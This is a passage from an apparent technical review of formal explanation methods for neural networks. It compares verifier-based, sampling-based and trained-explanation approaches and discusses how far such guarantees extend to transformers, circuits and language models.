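A greedy algorithm takes the feature with the smallest share first. It frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Also freeing feature 2 would bring the first total to 12, so feature 2 stays fixed.

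Choosing the largest allowed set is NP-hard when there are several wrong classes, but a greedy choice comes close. In a single round on four small networks, the greedy method took about a tenth as long as an exact solver, and its explanations were six to nine features larger on average.

A bound that allows every feature to vary is usually loose, and if the budget is already negative at the original input, FAME can't free anything. It therefore also calculates bounds that allow any set of at most $m$ features to vary. The earlier ReLU had an input of 0.6, which each feature could shift by 0.25, so it was stable with two free features but not with three. With ten such features, a bound that lets all of them vary has to relax the ReLU, whereas a bound for $m=2$ treats it exactly.

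The complete procedure is:

1. For each $m$, calculate the bounds and greedily choose a set of at most $m$ features that fits the budgets.
2. Free the largest set found.
3. Recalculate the bounds for a domain in which the freed features and at most $m$ others can vary. Repeat until no more features fit.
4. Test the remaining features individually with the same kind of bound.

The result is sufficient for the original network. FAME also shows that the linear bound can't certify any other single feature as safe to free. A stronger verifier might free some, so the result isn't necessarily subset-minimal. To guarantee subset-minimality, Boumazouza and colleagues search for counterexamples with a quick attack and then run VeriX+ on the features still undecided.

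The table compares average explanation sizes and times on the same computer. FC networks are fully connected and CNNs are convolutional.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 features, 14 s | 448, 0.4 s | 225, 9 s | 224, 14 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 features, 57 s | 190, 0.5 s | 122, 6 s | 114, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 313 features, 56 s | 243, 1 s | 333, 5 s | 333, 9 s |
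| Traffic signs, CNN | 338 features, 185 s | 379, 1.4 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138 s |

On the traffic-sign CNN, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find an explanation slightly smaller than the one VeriX+ found in 185 seconds. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanation was larger, with 333 features to VeriX+'s 313, which contradicts the paper's claim that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations". A single round of FAME gave only 243 features on that network. Repeating the procedure should free more features and shrink the explanation further, and the paper doesn't explain why it grew instead.

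The last step freed few features. On the traffic-sign CNN, the attack left about 220 of the 322 features undecided, and VeriX+ didn't free any of them. On the MNIST-CNN, it freed about nine out of 104. Boumazouza and colleagues call the number of undecided features the distance to minimality, but it is an upper limit on that distance. FAME's own explanations seem to have been nearly subset-minimal on these networks, which are small enough for a complete verifier.

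It is unclear whether this also holds for larger networks. The appendix reports results at ε = 2/255 for the small CIFAR-10 residual network on which VeriX+ had failed. Judging by its layer sizes, this network has at least 4,000 ReLUs. One round of FAME freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated tightening freed 476, so the explanations still contained more than half of the pixels, and it took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

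For the full procedure, including the individual tests, the appendix reports an average of only 241 freed pixels. Those tests can only free additional pixels, so the two averages are inconsistent. They may come from different sets of images, but the paper doesn't clarify this. Nobody knows how far either result is from minimal, because no complete verifier could finish.

### Sampling and probabilistic guarantees

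A probabilistic check runs the network on random inputs that match the original input on the fixed features and counts how often the decision stays the same. It doesn't need a verifier, so it works for any network that is fast enough to run many times.

For all 784 checks of a deletion run to be accurate to within 0.01 at once, with 95% confidence, each one needs about 52,000 random inputs, instead of the 18,400 for a single check. The total is about 41 million inputs, which is large but doesn't grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

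With δ = 0.95, such a run shows with high confidence that the decision persists for at least 94% of the random inputs. It doesn't rule out counterexamples, and it doesn't prove subset-minimality, since sufficiency isn't monotone under this definition.

The result also depends heavily on how the free features vary. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested MNIST explanations from Anchors, a sampling method. The decision stayed the same in 97.5% of cases when an attack changed the free pixels by up to 0.12, in 91% when the free pixels took random values, and in only 16% when they all became black.

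The global method of Koriche and Bounia guarantees that, with high probability, the error of the feature set it returns is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible for $k$ features. The error is the probability that two random inputs which agree on the features in the set receive different decisions.

Their experiments used networks with 100 ReLUs and 8 to 20 yes/no features, small enough to find the best set by brute force. The algorithm found it in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method. Its largest excess error was 0.004. In the detailed results, runs with $k=5$ took 4 to 41 minutes.

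The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The tolerance was 0.35. On a credit dataset, the best three features (checking account status, loan duration and savings) have an error of 0.247. Adding the tolerance gives a bound of 0.597, but the error can never exceed 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The runs also used only a hundredth of the samples that the theorem requires.

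Assuming that features are independent causes another problem. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, the best three features were "age over 31", "more than two prior offences" and "age under 25". Independent sampling creates impossible people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the decisions about them count towards the error. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their method ignores dependencies in real data.

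### Networks that output their own explanations

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to produce explanations, a method they call sufficient subset training (SST). The network has two outputs, the usual decision and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

During training, each input passes through the network twice, and only the features outside the explanation change on the second pass. The loss penalizes wrong decisions, decisions that change on the second pass, and large explanations. If the goal is sufficiency within ε, an attack chooses the changed values.

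The table shows the results for an attack with ε = 0.12.

| Dataset and network | Explanation (share of the input) | Survived the attack | Time per explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | 1.4% | 99.3% | about 10⁻⁶ s | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | about 10⁻⁵ s | −1.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | about 10⁻⁴ s | −4.7 |

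This is by far the fastest method, and it runs on networks that today's explanation proofs can't handle, but it provides no proof. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples to almost one in five explanations, and it may have missed counterexamples to the others. A verifier could test a finished explanation with a single sufficiency check, which is much less work than deletion, but even that check may be infeasible on a ResNet-50.

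The baseline definition is an exception, because checking whether an explanation is sufficient takes only one run of the network. On MNIST, with black as the baseline, 96.5% of the explanations from a network trained to produce sufficient ones passed this check. They contained 24% of the pixels on average.

Training takes roughly twice as much computation, or more if it includes attacks. The explanations also describe the newly trained network, so SST can't explain the decisions of a network that is already in use.

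A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates an existing one. Proofs about the surrogate can be quick, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for the original. Suppose the original is $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) and the surrogate is just $x_1$. The two agree on seven of the eight possible inputs. At (0,0,0), fixing $x_1$ guarantees that the surrogate returns 0. But the original returns 1 for (0,1,1), so $x_1$ alone is not a sufficient explanation of its decision at (0,0,0). Transferring the guarantee would require proving a limit on how far the two models can differ, as Bassan and colleagues did for networks with merged neurons.

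### Whether explanations with hundreds of pixels are useful

The explanations for the largest network cover more than half of the image, far more than the four or five features people can handle at once. Koriche and Bounia add that the number of combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of features. Wang and colleagues criticize VeriX for producing broad explanations that reveal little about the most dangerous mistake.

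De Palma and colleagues reply that a person can focus on the pixels with a counterexample. In one of their MNIST images, these pixels cover a small area and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. However, that is only one image, and they didn't test the explanations on people. Images have hundreds of such pixels on average, which is still a lot to look at.

Counting pixels may exaggerate the problem. A person sees a stroke or a patch of sky as one thing, so 200 neighbouring pixels needn't be 200 separate facts. This helps only if the pixels form recognizable shapes, which deletion isn't designed to produce.

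Knowing which pixels are free can be useful even when the explanation is unreadable. For example, an engineer may want to know whether the background can affect the recognition of a traffic sign. A proof that all the background pixels can vary within ε without changing the prediction answers that question, however many pixels the sign covers, and it takes only one sufficiency check. But a set containing most of the image does little to explain why the network made its decision, and the shorter alternatives either cover fewer cases or come without a proof.

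### What each method proves

In the first four rows, the guarantees cover changes of up to ε. The times are per explanation and come from different computers.

| Method | What is proved | What is not proved | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with timeouts | the explanation is sufficient | that the undecided features are necessary | 230,000 ReLUs | 14,318–25,487 s |
| Verifier-optimal (FaVeX) | the explanation is sufficient; some features have counterexamples | subset-minimality; whether the unknown features can vary | 230,000 ReLUs | 4,447–6,533 s |
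| FAME | the explanation is sufficient; the linear bound can't free any single further feature | subset-minimality for the network itself | residual network, at least 4,000 ReLUs | 1,935 s before the individual tests |
| ViTaX | one named class can't overtake the original one | that no other class can | network for 6,084-pixel images | about 15 s |
| Sampling, one decision | with high confidence, the decision persists with probability of about δ or more | that there are no counterexamples | any network that is fast to run | grows with the number of samples |
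| Spectral method of Koriche and Bounia | with enough samples, the average error is close to the best possible | anything about a single decision | 100 ReLUs, 20 features | up to 41 min |
| SST | nothing, except under the baseline definition | sufficiency within ε; minimality | ResNet-50 | about 10⁻⁴ s after training |
| Surrogate | the explanation is sufficient for the surrogate | anything about the original model | any model it can imitate | depends on the surrogate |

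## How far guarantees reach in transformers and language models

Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than the image classifiers discussed so far. No published work seems to have computed a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of words proven sufficient to determine the output, for a language model in everyday use. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 explanation methods for language models, including feature scores, attention visualizations and prompts that make the model write out its reasoning. None of its categories involves a proof. Existing guarantees cover small text classifiers, specially altered models, or a model's internal parts.

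### What counts as a change to a text

A language model converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes with those numbers. A word such as "not" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so whoever defines the perturbation domain has to decide which replacements it contains.

The strictest choice of replacements allows every token in the vocabulary at each free position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so ten free positions allow about 10⁴⁷ texts, most of them nonsense. If each position allows only the original word and four synonyms, there are 5¹⁰ texts, or about 9.8 million. A program can run a small classifier on all of them without a verifier, but the explanation then depends on which synonyms someone chose to list.

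A third option is to let the embedding vary within a distance ε, which suits existing verifiers because the domain is continuous. If ε is small, the domain may contain no other word, and the proof then covers no real substitution. If ε is large, a counterexample may lie at a point that corresponds to no word. Words with nearby embeddings can also differ in meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" often get similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

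In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues computed early robust explanations for text classifiers, using bounded changes of this kind. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues tried their reduced networks on a medical text classifier, the only language benchmark in the verifier competition at the time. An explanation took 0.71 seconds with the original network and 0.66 seconds with reduced ones, and had 6.7 features on average. Bassan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the network's few non-linear activations. The features seem to be coordinates of an embedding of the whole sentence. If so, an explanation lists about seven coordinates, and a reader can't tell from them which words mattered.

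### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU

Attention lets each token draw information from others. The network computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token that the current one can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

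Somani (2026) explains in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* that attention multiplies variable quantities twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Transformers also use LayerNorm, which divides each internal vector by its standard deviation, adding a square root and a division.

Simple interval bounds lose a lot of information in attention. Suppose the query and the key both equal $x$, which varies between −1 and 1. Their product, $x^2$, is never negative, but interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1. Softmax has a similar problem. If two tokens have scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, the weighted average is always 10, but interval bounds give a range from 5.4 to 14.6 because they don't account for the weights adding up to 1.

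Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs. Fixing a ReLU as on or off makes it linear, but a product stays non-linear however small the ranges of its factors. For ranges of width $a$ and $b$, the best linear bounds can be off by $ab/4$, and halving one range only halves that error. The verifier may still succeed if the margin is large enough, but it could keep splitting forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

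Long texts add to the work of proving a guarantee. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each head computes about 525,000 attention weights, so together they compute about 76 million.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) replaces the transformer with a simpler model in two steps. It first proves that a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, can reproduce the attention of a GPT-style model exactly by keeping running totals. It then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and weighted transitions, and tests whether the two match. Ordinary surrogate models come with no such test, but the formal guarantee covers only a restricted transformer architecture.

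### Explanations made of internal parts

An explanation can consist of parts of the network instead of input features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or attention heads, that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the outputs of all other components with preset values, often zero or an average. If each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 can be in or out of a circuit, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits.

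Even checking whether one circuit matches a network can be hard, for the same reason that checking sufficiency is hard. If the network computes a logical formula, an empty circuit that always returns 0 matches it if and only if no assignment makes the formula true. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report that a related task of understanding neural circuits is also hard to approximate.

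Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced an easier target, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and has at least one component whose removal would destroy it. Binary search finds one by removing components in a fixed order. Removing none preserves the behaviour and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in the order, removing one more component must destroy it. For 1,000 components, finding such a point takes about ten checks, but most of the remaining components may be unnecessary.

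Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this with stronger kinds of minimality in a toy network. It has two binary inputs and six components, and it returns 1 if an odd number of components return 1. Component 1 returns $x_2$, components 2 and 3 return $x_1$, components 4 and 5 return 1 if the inputs differ, and component 6 always returns 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network as a whole returns $x_2$. Each of these circuits does too:

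| Circuit | Strongest property | What can still go |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5,6} | quasi-minimal | component 6 |
| {1,2,3} | locally minimal | 2 and 3, but only together |
| {2,4} | subset-minimal | nothing, but {1} is smaller |
| {1} | smallest | nothing |

Sufficiency isn't monotone here, because {1} is sufficient and {1,2} isn't. Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a stricter test, which requires the circuit to match the network on every permitted input and to keep matching it when the removed components are set to any values they could have on those inputs. Adding a component back then can't break the match, because the test already covered every value that component could have. A single pass of deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal circuit. The proof assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs can itself occur, which may not be true of a real network.

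For each check, the verifier combines the network and the circuit into a single network, up to twice the original size, and bounds the difference between their outputs. The table compares circuits verified this way with circuits found by testing sample inputs. The third column gives the share of sample-tested circuits that stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the images.

| Dataset (unit) | Sampled circuit | Robust | Proved circuit | Time for the proved circuit |
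|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (filters) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (neurons) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (filters) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (filters) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. The proofs took up to 50 minutes, but the circuits grew by at most about three components. When Hadad and colleagues required robustness to the patched values instead, CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes. Treating a whole convolutional filter as one component keeps the number of checks low. All four networks process images, so these results don't show how the method would perform with attention.

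### What has been proved about language-model circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but it guarantees a different property, the stability of a circuit under small changes to the set of example prompts used to find it. Ordinarily, changing a few prompts can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues run the search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep the components that appear in nearly all of the resulting circuits.

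Suppose each run independently drops each example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in more than 90% of runs. If someone changes four examples, a run has a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance of dropping all four, in which case the change has no effect on it. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 34 percentage points, so it still appears in a majority of runs. Because the shares are estimates, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence. The method requires running the search many times but doesn't require a verifier.

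Certification shows that a circuit is stable, but a stable circuit can still misrepresent the model. In the experiments, the certified language circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones, with equal or better accuracy. That accuracy was measured on test prompts and is not proven.

Somani proved properties of a circuit in a model of the same size, after changing the model considerably. The modified model replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. It also uses piecewise-linear activations and has no LayerNorm. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Somani then replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules.

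The task was to decide whether a single or a double quotation mark closes a quotation. The circuit has three connections, from the embedding through one layer and one program to the output. For 1,280 prompts, the proof shows that the circuit picks the right mark, is unaffected by irrelevant changes and needs all three connections. It also shows that the choice stays the same when each number in the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

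That time doesn't indicate how long it would take to verify attention over a range of inputs, because no check had to do so. Within one prompt, the program's choice of position is constant and the sign of every activation is known, so most of the proof is exact arithmetic. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have answered the same questions, apart from rounding. Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and it concerns a vector that a single linear step turns into the output scores. If $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the output weights of the chosen mark and the other one, the margin can fall by at most

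$$\varepsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1.$$

Somani explicitly limits the claims to these prompts and this constructed model, and reports a counterexample outside the list. Matching brackets uses the same idea with different symbols, but the bracket-matching circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

A compact proof uses an understanding of the model's circuit to guarantee a minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The better the explanation, the higher this bound can be and the less computation the proof needs.

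*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried to prove performance guarantees for transformers with a single attention layer that return the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, for example, checking every list would take 16.8 million runs. Someone who knows how the model finds the maximum can check many lists at once, which shortens the proof.

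The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no recognizable structure. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and a worst-case proof must assume that all the resulting errors add up in the same harmful direction. A hundred errors of up to 0.1 each can total 10, but if their signs were random, the total would typically be about 1. Larger models have more layers in which such errors can build up, and the experiments didn't include the other layers of an ordinary transformer.

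### Whether guarantees can reach large models

Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, and Bassan and colleagues expect the same of their reduced networks. Progress on small networks supports these expectations. For one network that guides a taxiing aircraft, the reported time per explanation fell from 8,815 seconds in *VeriX* to 36 seconds with reduced networks, though the two runs may have used different hardware and settings.

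However, the vision transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and GPT-2 Small has about 1,600 times as many. Better verifiers also wouldn't necessarily make explanations short, since a decision may really depend on hundreds of words.

Somani concludes the opposite, that "we must build the object we can verify". A model's design affects the size of the encoding. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, encoding each connection in the circuit took about 113,000 logical statements with a piecewise-linear replacement for LayerNorm, 66,000 without any normalization, and 31,000 when programs also replaced attention.

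But a model can undo such a design during training. When Somani installed programs in the small model and retrained it, the model recovered its performance by bypassing them, so a proof about the programs would have explained little. At the larger scale, Somani froze all the other parameters to prevent this, but those parameters may already contain another route to the same answer. Like additive models and networks trained to explain themselves, this approach also leaves existing models unexplained.

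A third group considers approximate explanations good enough, partly because strict ones can be too long to be useful. Bassan and colleagues call this a common criticism. The paper on compact proofs suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, which would ease the problem of accumulating errors.

The circuits found by sampling matched the network on the sampled inputs, but on every dataset more than half of them failed under small changes. Palikhe and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation of a language model's answer can miss how the model reached it. An approximate explanation may be enough for finding bugs, since a person can test each suspicion afterwards, but it can't support a claim that a feature never affects a decision.

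### A limit that doesn't depend on runtime

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) argues that some explanations can't exist, however much computing power is available. It proves that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation.

They define each condition mathematically:

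- The complexity $C(y\mid x)$ of the correct output $y$ for an input $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$.
- A model performs well if it gives correct outputs a high probability $Q(y\mid x)$, which makes $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ small.
- An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful for the input $x$ if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.
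- An explanation must be short for people to understand it. Being short isn't enough, but the proof only needs this one requirement.

If $|e_x|$ is the number of characters in the explanation and each takes at most $L$ bits, then

$$-\log Q(y\mid x)+L|e_x|+2\log(L|e_x|+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The reason is that a faithful explanation can be used to compress the output. Anyone who has it can calculate the model's probabilities and then needs only about $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ more bits to specify $y$. Together, the explanation and those bits form a program for $y$, which can't be shorter than the shortest one.

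Suppose the shortest program for a long answer has 100,000 bits, and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs about 80,000 bits, or 11,000 characters at seven bits each, which is several pages for a single prompt. The model's code and weights are always a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could read them.

The theorem matters only when the gap between $C(y\mid x)$ and $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ is large. A text can be hard to compress because many continuations are equally good. A good model then spreads its probability over them, so $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ is also large and the inequality may allow a very short explanation. Suzuki and Wang show that the two quantities aren't always close. But they say that the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to calculate, and they treat the claim that language tasks have no short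 solution as a hypothesis.

The result matters little for the classifiers in most research on formal explanations, because naming one of ten classes takes only about four bits, so $C(y\mid x)$ is tiny. A completely faithful explanation for one image, in this sense, can be a list of ten probabilities, which doesn't show which pixels mattered. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also covers internal workings if the network's internal values count as part of its output, and a complete explanation would then have to reproduce all of those values.

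Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. A sufficient explanation is incomplete in this way, since it covers only one decision and doesn't give the output probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out short sufficient explanations, even for large language models. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on incomplete explanations to future work.
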